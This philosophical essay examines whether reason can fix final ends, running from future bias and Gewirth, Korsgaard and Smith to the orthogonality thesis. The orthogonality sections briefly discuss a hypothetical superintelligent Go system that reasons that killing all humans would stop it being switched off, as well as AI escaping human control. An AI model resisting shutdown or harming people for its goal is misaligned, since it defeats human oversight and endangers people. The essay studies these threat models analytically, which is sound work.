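Tom Dougherty gave one in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (2011). Suppose a future-biased patient also dislikes risk, so she will accept slightly more pain on average to make the worst result less bad. On Monday, her doctors toss a coin and don't tell her how it landed. After heads she will have four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday, which a drug will make her forget, and one hour on Thursday. After tails she will have nothing on Tuesday and three hours on Thursday. She can take one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday:

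| Thursday's surgery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No pills | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Monday's pill only | 31 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| Both pills | 1 hour 1 minute | 3 hours 1 minute |

On Monday, heads is the worse result, because it means five hours of pain in total and tails means three. She takes the first pill because it makes heads less bad. By Wednesday she no longer cares about Tuesday's pain, so tails is now worse and she takes the second pill. Together the pills give her an extra minute of pain whichever way the coin landed, and on both days she would have preferred to take neither. Foreseeing this doesn't help her, because if she refused the first pill, she would still take the second on Wednesday. That would leave her with 5 hours 30 minutes of pain after heads, which on Monday she thinks is worse than taking both.

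A defender of future bias can blame the patient's dislike of risk instead. Each pill adds half a minute of pain on average, so a patient who cared only about the average would refuse both, however future-biased she was. But people don't usually consider caution about pain a fault. The argument therefore gives the patient a reason to give up her caution or her bias, but she has to decide which.

In *Against Time Bias* (2015), Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan direct the other argument at people who condemn near bias but accept future bias. Greene and Sullivan assume that it is permissible to choose an option you know you won't regret over one you know you will. Suppose a woman who gives no weight to past pleasures can have a splendid dinner tonight or a slice of toast next month. If she chooses the dinner, she will wish tomorrow that she still had the toast to look forward to. If she chooses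 the toast, she won't mind tomorrow that she missed the dinner. Future bias could make it permissible to give up a much greater pleasure just because it comes earlier, which seems absurd.

She could reply that she will regret missing the dinner this evening, or that she need not defer to tomorrow's regret because she can predict that it will come only from a change in her position in time. Arthur Prior pointed out in 1959 that people are relieved when something unpleasant is over, and many philosophers think this attitude needs no defence. Others think it is neither rational nor irrational.

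### "Tuesday", "now" and "mine"

If a pain is equally bad whenever it occurs, it is hard to see why the person who feels it should care about its timing. Chappell explains how Parfit uses this point against rational egoists, who hold that people should always do what is best for themselves. Egoists say it is irrational to prefer a small benefit now to a much greater one later, but not irrational to prefer a small benefit for oneself to a much greater one for someone else. They can defend the first claim by saying that a pain feels just as bad at another time, but it also feels just as bad in another person. Parfit concludes that egoists should be neutral about both time and persons, or about neither.

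*The Politics of the Self* describes a thought experiment about creatures whose lives consist of brief moments, each with no concern for the others. Such a creature is harder to imagine than a group of people who don't care about one another, though the pattern of indifference is the same. So familiarity may partly explain why we find indifference to one's own future stranger than indifference to other people.

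In one sense, "Tuesday" is more arbitrary than "now" or "mine". Every choice is made by someone at some time, so people can't act without knowing who they are and what they can do now, whereas they can choose without a word for Tuesday. Yet a patient also needs to know which bed is hers before she can lie down in it, and this doesn't make her pain worse than her neighbour's. A sharp cutoff doesn't explain the difference either, because the boundary between people is at least as sharp as a line drawn at a mile.

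Intuitions about these cases can't do much to change the Tuesday man. *Rational choice* points out that someone who hears that his choice is counterintuitive can agree and ask why he should care. The intuitions may still be evidence for a reader choosing between theories of rationality. If she imagines a man whose Monday and Tuesday preferences don't conflict and who suffers on Tuesdays as much as anyone, and she is still sure he is irrational, she has some reason to reject the Humean view. But if she thinks he is irrational because like cases deserve like treatment, she has to decide whether her own pain and a stranger's are like cases. If she says they are not, she is making the same kind of judgement about which differences matter that Broome needed to condemn Herb's preferences among shares.

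## Arguments meant to reach every rational agent

A woman who cares about her own pain but not a stranger's has decided that the difference between them matters, and no rule of consistency can show that she is mistaken. Some philosophers think that acting for reasons commits her to caring about the stranger anyway. If they are right, some arguments apply to every agent, including those who don't share the intuition that agony is worth avoiding.

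### From prudence to altruism

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel starts from people's concern for their own future. Suppose a woman will move to Rome next year and will then have a reason to speak Italian. Nagel thinks she already has a reason to take lessons, even if she has no desire to take them now. He argues that concern for other people has a similar basis:

1. If someone will have a reason to want something later, she has a reason to promote it now, whatever she wants now.
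2. This is because all the times in her life are equally real, so what counts as a reason can't depend on which of them is the present.
3. Other people are as real as she is, so what counts as a reason can't depend on which person she is.
4. So if her own pain gives her a reason to relieve it, other people's pain gives her a reason to relieve theirs.

Premise 3 is the most open to objection. An egoist can agree that other people are real and still say that each person has a reason to relieve only their own pain. This principle applies to everyone in the same way.

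Nagel has two replies to the egoist. The first is that if a man were standing on her foot, she would not only want him to move but also think that he had a reason to. The second is that if she looked at herself from the outside, as one person among many, she could no longer see her pain as something to be relieved, although she sees it that way from the inside. Nagel considers this split a kind of solipsism. But the egoist can want the man to move without thinking that her pain gives him a reason to. She can also judge from the outside that the woman with the sore foot has a reason to free it, and be moved when she learns that she is that woman. Nagel later accepted that some reasons apply only to particular people.

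The argument also works only on an agent who accepts premise 1. Someone who doesn't care about her future can reject it, and an egoist who sees the parallel could give up prudence instead of becoming an altruist.

### From needing freedom to granting it

Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) starts from something that even an imprudent agent needs. In outline:

1. I act for purposes that I regard as good.
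2. I can't act for any purpose without some freedom and well-being.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must claim a right to them, which means that other people ought not to take them away.
5. My only ground for this claim is that I am an agent with purposes.
6. Every other agent has the same ground, so I must grant everyone the same right.

Gewirth calls his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. Stuart Armstrong mentions in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the computer scientist A. Kornai has proposed it as a starting point for work on the morality of AI systems.

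Most critics attack the move from step 3 to step 4. A chess player may need her opponent to make a mistake in order to win, but she needn't think that he ought to make one. Freedom matters much more to her than a game, because she needs it for everything she does, but needing something badly is different from having a right to it. Bernard Williams similarly objected that an agent can want others not to interfere with him without holding that any rule forbids them to.

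A follower of Gewirth could answer that the "ought" in step 4 expresses only the agent's standpoint. But then step 6 means only that, from your standpoint, I ought not to interfere with you, and I can accept this without having any reason to leave you alone. Christine Korsgaard raised the related objection that Gewirth treats reasons as essentially private. Deryck Beyleveld calls this objection unfounded and argues that Kantians like Korsgaard ought to accept Gewirth's argument. The argument still needs an account of how one person's need gives someone else a reason to act.

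If it succeeded, it would limit how people pursue their ends more than the ends themselves. A stamp collector could still want nothing but stamps, as long as she didn't rob or imprison other collectors to get them.

### From valuing anything to valuing humanity

Korsgaard's own argument resembles Hume's chain of "why" questions, but it stops somewhere else. Samuel Kahn, in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument* (2023), reconstructs it like this:

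1. Rational agents necessarily regard their ends as objectively good.
2. Nothing is objectively good independently of rational beings.
3. If premises 1 and 2 are true, rational agents necessarily regard their capacity for rational choice as unconditionally good.
4. If they regard it that way, they should always treat humanity as an end in itself.
5. So rational agents should always treat humanity as an end in itself.

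"Humanity" here means the capacity for rational choice in any agent, human or not. Kahn illustrates premise 3 with someone who decides to eat a piece of chocolate. By premise 1, she regards eating it as good. It is good only because she wants it, but wanting something isn't enough to make it good, since a man with gout may want red meat that will make him ill. So eating the chocolate must also contribute to her happiness. Korsgaard follows Kant in holding that happiness is good only if the person deserves it, and that a person deserves it only if she has a good will. A good will is the capacity for rational choice working as it should, so the chain of conditions ends with that capacity.

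A Humean will object to premise 1, which is probably the hardest to defend. It implies that anyone who says he doesn't care whether his ends are bad must be lying or confused. Korsgaard defends it by arguing that people who act take themselves to be guided by reason, and that reason pursues what is objectively good. But Hume's man takes himself to be guided by reason when he exercises for his health, and he hates pain without having any view about whether its absence is objectively good.

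Someone might accept premise 1 but resist premise 4 by valuing the capacity for rational choice only in herself. Kahn doesn't discuss this possibility, but he raises a similar one against Korsgaard's attempt to extend her argument to animals. Korsgaard argues that people also value themselves as creatures that can suffer, so consistency requires them to value every such creature. A critic can answer that he values his animal nature only as the animal nature of a *rational* being. Korsgaard thinks nobody could say this sincerely. If you were about to lose your reason permanently and could decide now whether someone would torture you afterwards, she expects you would care a great deal.

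Kahn doubts that the argument for valuing all sentient animals reaches every rational agent. When he asks students whether they should fear being tortured after having their memories erased, only a handful say yes, and he thinks people could be just as sincerely indifferent about losing their reason. He also points out that many people care what happens to their own corpses, but it doesn't follow that they value corpses in general. He concludes that people can consistently either treat all sentient animals as ends in themselves or say that they value sentience only in rational beings.

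An egoist can escape the original argument in the same way, by saying that she values rational choice only when it is her own. Maurice also avoided inconsistency by describing more precisely what he cared about. A critic can ask whether either description is sincere, but if the egoist's is, the critic can't fault her for inconsistency.

### The agent who is content not to be one

Korsgaard has also argued that people make themselves into agents by following the principles of reason and morality. Philosophers call this type of theory *constitutivism* because it derives what people ought to do from what constitutes agency. *Agency and Responsibility* objects that her account of agency is too restrictive. If people become agents by following these principles, it is hard to explain how an agent can act irrationally or immorally.

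David Enoch raised a more general objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if Korsgaard is right that an agent must aim to unify herself under such principles, someone could reply that she is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without that aim. Likewise, someone who moves chess pieces around without caring about checkmate may agree that she isn't playing chess and ask why she should play it instead of her own game.

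Constitutivists often answer that people can give up chess but not agency. It seems that only an agent can even ask for a reason to be an agent. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that agency can give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This is plausible in other cases. For example, a mother has reasons to look after her child whether or not she had any reason to become a mother.

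Both answers depend on how much agency includes. If being an agent only means having ends and taking means to them, everyone who acts is an agent, but being one doesn't require concern for other people. If agency also includes a commitment to morality, a clever and determined criminal may not be an agent, even though he can plan, bargain and worry about being caught. Telling him that he isn't an agent gives him no reason to stop unless he wants to be one. A constitutivist has to find a feature of agency that such a criminal can't avoid and that commits him to morality.

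### Would ideal reasoners want the same things?

Michael Smith took a different route in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Instead of looking for a commitment that every agent already has, he asked what agents would want if nobody could fault their desires or beliefs. They would know everything relevant about how to achieve their ends, and their desires would be suitably general and would fit together as well as possible. Smith claimed that all such agents would end up with the same basic desires:

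1. Coherence requires people to want what they believe to be desirable.
2. So when an argument changes someone's belief about what is desirable, her desires will change too, as far as she is coherent.
3. Ideal reasoners would eventually agree about what is desirable.
4. So they would eventually have the same basic desires.

The claim covers every possible reasoner, not just human beings. As Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, even if everyone alive wanted only as much pleasure as possible, their agreement would be accidental, and people in another world might all agree on something else.

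Critics attacked premise 3, and Smith now accepts that his argument for it failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon. Each considers the other's premises, finds grounds for rejecting them, and makes his own beliefs as coherent as he can. Shinger ends up a utilitarian who wants to maximise the total amount of good. Shcanlon thinks morality depends on principles people could justify to one another.

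If ideal reasoners must agree, at least one of these two philosophers isn't ideal, and Smith needs to explain what is wrong with that philosopher. Smith can't say that the philosopher began from false premises about what is desirable, because on Smith's theory what is desirable depends on what ideal reasoners would agree about. In 1994, Smith blamed such failures on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now says he never showed how to recognise either without already assuming which desires ideal reasoners would share.

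Smith's new argument starts from what makes an agent a good one. A good parasite is good at living off its host, and he thinks the concept of an agent contains a similar standard. The best agents do what they have most reason to do, and they do so *robustly*, meaning that they would still do what they had most reason to do if circumstances were different.

Smith argues that, on the Humean view, even an ideal agent is easily thwarted. He credits Nagel with first noticing that what someone wants now for her future may conflict with what she will want then, so she may sabotage her later self. Other agents may also get in her way. She would be safer if everyone wanted all agents to have the capacities to pursue their ends, and wanted not to interfere with one another. Smith concludes that anyone who lacks these desires is open to rational criticism.

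Smith's argument would achieve more than the consistency axioms, which never favour an end over its opposite. If we reversed all of an agent's preferences, they would still be consistent, but she would lose Smith's two desires. But the argument would only make agents share these two desires, and their other reasons would still depend on whatever else they wanted.

The argument has a gap between what would help agents in general and what any particular agent should want. A tyrant benefits when other people don't want to interfere with him, but he gains much less from not wanting to interfere with them. Smith avoids this problem by supposing that ideal agents live only among other ideal agents, but the tyrant doesn't live among ideal agents. And a tyrant who hears that he is a poor specimen of the kind "agent" can give the shmagent's reply. Smith also leaves for later the task of showing that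 his conception of an ideal agent is the best one.

### A reason from almost any desire

In *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, Mark Schroeder (2007) tries to find moral reasons for everyone while keeping the Humean view. He describes two men invited to a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie loves dancing, so the dancing is a reason for him to go. Bradley can't stand it, so for him it is a reason to stay away. Humeans conclude that every reason depends on a desire. This seems to allow too few reasons, since someone who doesn't care about morality or other people's pain would have no reason not to torture children.

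Schroeder answers that one reason can depend on several desires at once. Susan wants coffee, so the fact that there is coffee in the lounge is a reason for her to go there. She also wants to discuss her work with other philosophers, who gather wherever there is coffee, and this desire is enough to make the same fact a reason for her to go. It would still be a reason if she stopped wanting coffee. Perhaps some facts are reasons for everyone because *any* desire a person might have would be enough to make them reasons.

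For this to work, an action must be able to promote a desire without doing much to satisfy it. Schroeder imagines a driver who wants to be home by six and can take one of three routes, called Timely, Compromise and Scenic. Timely will get him home by six but is ugly. Compromise is prettier and gives him an even chance. Scenic is just as pretty as Compromise but will certainly make him late. His wish to be home by six gives him some reason to take Compromise, because it counts in favour of Compromise over Scenic. Schroeder thinks this would be true even if the chance were only 1 per cent. He suggests that acting morally might promote nearly any desire at least that much, though he admits this claim still needs a great deal of defence.

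Even if the claim is true, the reasons may be very weak. Suppose a cruel emperor's desire to see people suffer has a strength of 100. Torturing a prisoner would raise the emperor's chance of satisfying that desire by 50 percentage points. Sparing the prisoner would help the emperor keep his throne, and so raise that chance by 0.1 of a percentage point. If we multiply the strength of the desire by the change in probability, his reason to torture the prisoner has a weight of 50 and his reason to spare him has a weight of 0.1.

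Schroeder rejects this way of weighing reasons, which he calls Proportionalism, and thinks Humeans never had a good argument for it. But he needs another account on which the reason to spare the prisoner outweighs the reason to torture him. Even if he has one, the emperor has gained only a reason to act differently, and can spare the prisoner while still wanting people to suffer.

### What Caligula can say

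The emperor is a version of the coherent Caligula, whom Allan Gibbard invented in a 1999 discussion of Korsgaard's work. This Caligula knows all the relevant facts, plans well and has no desires that conflict with his wish to make others suffer. He can answer each of the arguments so far:

| Argument | Caligula's answer |
|---|---|
| Nagel's | He agrees that other people's pain is as real as his own. He would not enjoy causing it otherwise. |
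| Gewirth's | He needs his freedom and will fight for it, but he doesn't claim a right to it. |
| Korsgaard's | He wants suffering without thinking that it is objectively good. |
| Smith's | He doesn't mind being a bad specimen of an agent. |
| Schroeder's | He may have a slight reason to spare his victims, and he will weigh it against the others. |

His opponents can object that describing someone as coherent doesn't prove that such a person is possible. A novelist can write about a mathematician who finds the largest prime number, even though there is no such number. Caligula's values may likewise contain a contradiction that nobody has noticed.

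Caligula's preferences do not make him incoherent if coherence means satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory, because those axioms permit any assignment of utilities to outcomes. A critic who calls him incoherent must therefore have a stricter kind of coherence in mind, and has to show that he violates it. Until someone does, it is reasonable to think that he could exist, although this has not been proved.

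Caligula may still be wrong. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, observes that two people could agree about every scientific fact and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for itself. The one who is wrong may understand every concept involved and make no mistake in logic. So if people have moral knowledge, they must get it from something besides natural facts and the meanings of words. Some philosophers suggest that it comes from a power of intuition, but Caligula may lack that power.

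### For every argument, a mind it doesn't move

Caligula is a single example, but Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a method for producing more. Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) can be reconstructed in three steps:

1. A mind is a physical system, and accepting an argument is a physical event in it.
2. For any system that responds to an argument by accepting it, someone could build another that responds by rejecting it.
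3. So for every argument, there is a possible mind that it doesn't convince.

To illustrate step 2, Yudkowsky imagines a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts a certain argument. An engineer could build an almost identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor. At that point, a little gray man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, however good the argument is. He concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

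He also offers a counting argument, though most of the support for his conclusion comes from the gray man example. A trillion bits of information can specify 2 to the trillionth power different minds, so any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This argument is weaker because a claim can have many chances to be false and still be true. For example, every one of those minds can be specified with a trillion bits.

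One might object that a mind with a gray man in it is broken, and that a fault in its wiring is different from disagreement. But minds can also disagree without any interference. Suppose three of them watch someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, and then estimate the probability that the next ball will be red:

- One expects the future to resemble the past. By a standard rule, its estimate is (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7.
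- Another started with the opposite expectation, that whatever has happened often is less likely to happen again. Its estimate is 2/7.
- The last is certain that a monkey filled the barrel by picking each ball independently, with a 1/4 chance of red each time. Its estimate is still 1/4, as it would be after any other five draws.

All three follow the laws of probability but differ in their *priors*, the probabilities they assigned before seeing any balls. We can't settle their dispute by removing every assumption and seeing what pure reason would conclude. Yudkowsky thinks a mind without any assumptions would be something like a rock.

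### Why mathematics has the same problem

Some readers took this to show that morality is less objective than science. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* replies that the same is true of every subject. A mind could accept "if A then B" and "A" but never infer B, like Carroll's Tortoise. Another could expect its methods to work next time because they have always failed before. No argument would persuade either, but hardly anyone concludes that logic and physics are matters of opinion. The post adds that the Earth would still be old even if there were a mind that no evidence could convince of it.

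This is a good reply to anyone who argues only from the existence of unpersuadable minds. But a commenter on the post points out that people often use "universally compelling argument" to mean one that would persuade any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. Such minds would presumably all come to accept modern physics, but it is much less clear that they would all come to value life or beauty, since a mind that wants only paperclips might be excellent at physics.

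The commenter's critics suspected circular reasoning. If "sane" just means "persuaded by the arguments we find compelling", then all sane minds agree by definition. Another commenter answered that a sane mind is one that tends to draw true conclusions from many kinds of evidence. But under that definition, someone who believes in moral truths can say that the paperclip maximiser has missed some of them and so isn't fully sane.

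A mind that expects the future to be unlike the past will tend to fail at whatever it tries, whether it wants paperclips or world peace. It may never admit that its method is bad, but we can judge the method by the mind's own ends. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, need not fail by its own standard. Reasoning about facts therefore differs from choosing ends. This doesn't prove that there are no truths about which ends are worth having, because a moral realist can say that such truths exist but are of no use to a paperclip maximiser.

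### Any intelligence with any goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. It is narrower than Yudkowsky's claim because it concerns minds that reason very well, not minds that can't reason. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He thinks a highly intelligent machine could care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

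The thesis needs some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says the thesis is false taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents could have almost any goal that isn't too complex to use and doesn't refer to their intelligence in this way.

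Armstrong's main argument uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Its method is the same whatever earns the reward, so a designer can give it any measurable goal. AIXI can't exist, because it would need unlimited computing power. But Armstrong imagines asking an agent with such powers to design a smaller one that could exist and would pursue the same goal. There is no obvious reason why the more powerful agent would have to fail at this.

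He then lists what someone who denies the thesis must believe about at least one goal. For example, suppose a powerful and truthful being orders a human society to design an efficient algorithm with that goal, and gives it a million years and huge resources. The being will reward the society if it succeeds and destroy it if it fails, and promises never to run the algorithm. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that the society would fail however hard it tried.

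A weakness of the AIXI argument is that AIXI pursues its reward signal, so it pursues the goal only as long as the signal tracks that goal. The argument about the human society avoids this problem, but it relies on plausibility and doesn't prove that the society would succeed. Armstrong claims only that his evidence makes the thesis more likely for agents that people could build.

### Possible, likely and rational

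Parfit believed that the Tuesday man's indifference is irrational, and Bostrom takes no position on this. The man could still be an excellent planner, so he could be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Someone can therefore accept the thesis that such an agent is possible and still hold that the agent is irrational.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory of motivation. Suppose Hume was wrong and some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is bad, can motivate people without a desire. Bostrom says that a very intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. Its mind might even contain nothing like beliefs and desires. If any of these is possible, a very intelligent agent could still pursue a terrible goal.

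An agent may be possible but very unlikely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that almost all combinations of intelligence and goals are possible from the claim that all combinations are about equally likely. It criticizes Armstrong for wording that suggests the stronger claim when he argues only against the extreme view that every superintelligence people design would have one of a small set of goals.

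Recent disagreements about the thesis depend partly on this distinction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls stories about paperclip maximisers highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence is completely separate from values. In living things, perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with needs, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reason to expect evolved minds to have certain values. It is weaker evidence about minds that arise in other ways, and it doesn't show that other combinations of intelligence and values are impossible.

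Other recent papers retain the thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes it to mean that training a very capable AI system doesn't guarantee it will care about human welfare or the objective moral good. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes optimising for a goal (intelligence) from judging whether the goal is worth optimising for (wisdom). It reasons that if intelligence implied wisdom, the thesis would be false. Someone who thinks intelligence does imply wisdom could accept this reasoning and reject the thesis.

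### A Go player that can think about ethics

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, come close to that view. They discuss an argument that AI threatens human survival because it could become superintelligent and escape human control, and because any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). They object that "intelligence" means something different in each premise. An AI system that could escape human control would need *general* intelligence, which covers everything humans can think about, including ethics. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. They conclude that the argument fails, though they agree that a badly designed AI system with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage.

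One argument involves a superintelligent system that wants to win at Go. The system may realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. The question is then why it wouldn't also realise that killing all humans is bad, or that it should reflect on its goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that a system able to consider a claim may still be unable to conclude that it is true. Any superintelligent system can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it will be too intelligent to believe it. Likewise, if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go" and killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins, the system will correctly reject the claim that killing everyone is bad.

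He agrees that the system could reflect on its goal, though he is unsure how often it would. But like the paperclip maximiser considering thumbtacks, it would judge any new goal by its present one, so he expects it to change its goal only in special cases, such as when a stronger agent threatens it.

This answer assumes that words like "bad" have no meaning independent of an agent's goals, and Häggström admits that he may be wrong about that. He says a superintelligent system would give up its goal for morality if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would move the agent to act. He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out.

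Häggström also concedes that part of his reasoning is circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström replied that if it changed its goal for that reason, it had never been a paperclip maximiser, because it must have wanted to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. Here he assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what Lindenfors was questioning.

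### One end point, several or none

An agent that keeps reflecting on its goals and revising them might eventually reach a goal that it no longer wants to change. Following a suggestion by Armstrong, Häggström asks how many such end points there could be:

| End points | Which goal the agent ends up with |
|---|---|
| Almost every goal | Usually the one it started with |
| Several | One of a limited set, depending on where it started |
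| One | The same goal, wherever it started |
| None | It never settles on one |

The orthogonality thesis suggests that almost every goal is an end point. If the three conditions for moral agreement hold, there is probably only one end point. Häggström notes that there could still be more than one if the true morality sometimes allows agents to break ties differently.

Nobody has shown which row is right, but Singer and Scanlon illustrate how there could be several end points. Both have changed their minds in response to argument, and neither finds any reason to move further. If there are several end points, argument could still change what agents want for its own sake, and reflection might lead them to abandon a goal that many of them started with. But it would not necessarily bring them together. Two agents who began with nearly the same values might be heading for different end points,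 and would then disagree more as they reasoned more carefully.

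## Deliberating about ends that are vague or unknown

Singer and Scanlon could have written down what they valued at each stage of their reasoning, but many people can't. A person may want a good career without knowing what would count as one, and may also want things that conflict with it. The formal theories offer her little help. Preference logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, usually studies the preferences of rational individuals, and the rule for comparing means requires a utility, U(O), for every outcome. She can't supply those numbers if she doesn't know what a good career is.

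### Working out what an end consists in

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, asks how to heal a patient, not whether to. This sounds like the instrumentalist view that reasoning covers only means, which Aurel Kolnai argued against in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). In *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975–76), David Wiggins then argued that Aristotle's own words leave room for deliberation about ends, because a thing's parts contribute to it as well as its causes. Buying a train ticket helps bring about a holiday, while walking in the hills is part of the holiday. Wiggins thought that the difficulty for someone who wants a satisfying profession is often to find a description of one that he can accept and live by, rather than to work out how to bring it about.

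Henry Richardson built a theory on this idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Roughly, one end *specifies* another if it adds detail about what, how, when or for whom, and if anything that achieves the more detailed end also achieves the original. If S(E) is the set of outcomes that would achieve an end E, a specification E′ must satisfy

S(E′) ⊆ S(E)

This condition is too weak by itself, since "a good career that starts on a Tuesday" meets it. Richardson judges a specification by how well it fits with the person's other ends and commitments.

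Suppose a chemistry graduate wants a good career:

1. She thinks about the jobs she has had. An insurance office paid her well and bored her, but she looked forward to tutoring, which paid badly. She decides that a good career, for her, means difficult work that helps particular people.
2. Surgery, teaching and running a pharmacy all fit that description.
3. She has promised to look after her father, who is ill, and she takes this to mean living near him. Surgical training would move her from one hospital to another, so she rules out surgery.
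4. She also plays in a string quartet most evenings. The pharmacy stays open late, which leaves teaching.

But her promise is vague too. Looking after her father could mean arranging good care for him and visiting every weekend, in which case she could train as a surgeon. She can ask him which arrangement he would prefer. If he has no preference, she has to decide which reading of the promise she can accept. A friend who points out that surgery conflicts with the promise can make her give up a reading of one of her commitments, but the conflict doesn't determine which reading she gives up. The stamp collector had the same freedom, though she was repairing existing preferences, while the graduate is forming hers for the first time.

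By the end, the graduate may want to teach for its own sake. Teaching is then part of what makes her career good, rather than a cause of her having a good career. Her reasoning has given her a new terminal preference, which Hume's account of reasoning seems to leave out because it covers only comparing ideas and tracing causes. A Humean can answer that her other wants determined her choice at every step. The method also works on any end. Caligula could specify "making others suffer" just as carefully, and rule out the methods that would keep him from the theatre.

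### An argument about listening to arguments

In 2009, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, discussed whether someone unsure of her ends should let arguments shape them. The discussion began under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a post in which the computer engineer Wei Dai asked what it means to give some possible worlds more weight than others. He leaned towards the answer that the weights measure how much a person cares about each world. A commenter asked whether Dai couldn't simply choose his preferences to produce any behaviour he liked, since preferences are arational. Dai replied that preferences may be arational but are "not completely arbitrary", and that moral philosophy contains arguments about what to prefer, though these are generally much weaker than arguments about rationality.

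The commenter could see how an argument might show that preferences should be consistent, or derive subgoals from a supergoal, but pointed out that agents as different as human beings and paperclip maximisers could meet these requirements. Dai answered that he didn't know what many of his preferences should be, and asked how he could find out except by listening to arguments. The commenter thought this was close to the opposite of rationality, since a goal-driven agent has no reason to invite others to change its goals in ways it can't foresee.

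Dai thought this was true of a rational agent but not of a human trying to become more rational, because humans don't have well-defined preferences to protect. They could imitate a rational agent by refusing to listen and filling in the vague parts of their preferences at random, or with indifference, but that made little sense to him.

The consistency axioms can't explain why it makes little sense to choose a career by drawing one from a hat. If a graduate drew "pharmacy" and somehow came to want it most, her preferences could satisfy every axiom. If she would consider this a bad way to decide, she is looking for something besides consistency, and the dispute is over whether it exists.

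Vladimir Nesov, who also took part, thought there was. He compared arguments about preferences to proofs. A proof shows whether a statement is true without changing the statement, and an argument can help a person compute what her preference implies without changing the preference. He added that an agent may have a completely specified preference and never know everything about it, just as someone can have a program's full source code and be unable to tell whether the program will ever stop. For example, a program could check the even numbers above 2 in turn and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Its code is only a few lines long and determines whether it stops, yet mathematicians spent centuries trying to find out.

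Nesov admitted that people handle arguments badly and may end up with a somewhat different preference, which is a loss by the standard of the original one. But refusing to listen to arguments also does harm, because a person who doesn't understand what she wants will pursue it badly.

The commenter doubted that humans have preferences of the kind Nesov described. A designer could build an agent whose preferences were separate from its memory and planning, then ask how it would behave if only its preferences were different. In people, preferences, memory and planning all affect one another, and hunger or tiredness may sway someone who is revising her values during a philosophical discussion. The commenter suggested saying that people modify their minds rather than their preferences. If "preference" means whatever a person's behaviour happens to optimise, it changes all the time, whether or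 not she hears any arguments.

Hunger alone doesn't refute Nesov, since tired mathematicians make mistakes without changing the theorems. But theorems follow from axioms that mathematicians can write down, and it is unclear what the graduate has in place of axioms. Sometimes there is an obvious candidate, as with Fehige's man who says he wants fame but can discover, by picturing it fully, that he never did. The graduate's wish for a good career, however, may be too vague to settle whether she should become a teacher or a surgeon. In that case, she has no fixed preference that she could work out by argument.

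### Telling discovery from change

Lang and van der Torre (2008) observe that "preference change" is more ambiguous than "belief change" and seems to cover a wider variety of processes. They focus on how preferences change after someone learns a new fact. Hume's man with the bad-tasting fruit is an easy case of this type, because his end stays the same. In the harder cases, an argument changes what a person wants even though she learns no new fact.

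If an agent has discovered what she already wanted, she should have reached the same result whatever order she heard the arguments in. This isn't enough, since a drug that turned everyone into a stamp collector would also produce the same result in any order. Her earlier attitudes must also explain her result, and in the drug case they don't.

Suppose the graduate hears three arguments, each persuasive by itself. One favours teaching over surgery (T ≻ S), another surgery over the pharmacy (S ≻ P), and another the pharmacy over teaching (P ≻ T). She accepts each conclusion as it comes, unless it conflicts with those she has already accepted. Whichever argument comes last will conflict with the other two:

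| Argument she hears last and rejects | Her final ranking |
|---|---|
| T ≻ S | S ≻ P ≻ T |
| S ≻ P | P ≻ T ≻ S |
| P ≻ T | T ≻ S ≻ P |

She can hear the arguments in six orders, and each career ends up ranked first in two of them. All three rankings are transitive, and she follows her own rule correctly every time. But a friend who wants her to become a surgeon can get that result, without telling her anything false, by presenting the argument for teaching over surgery last.

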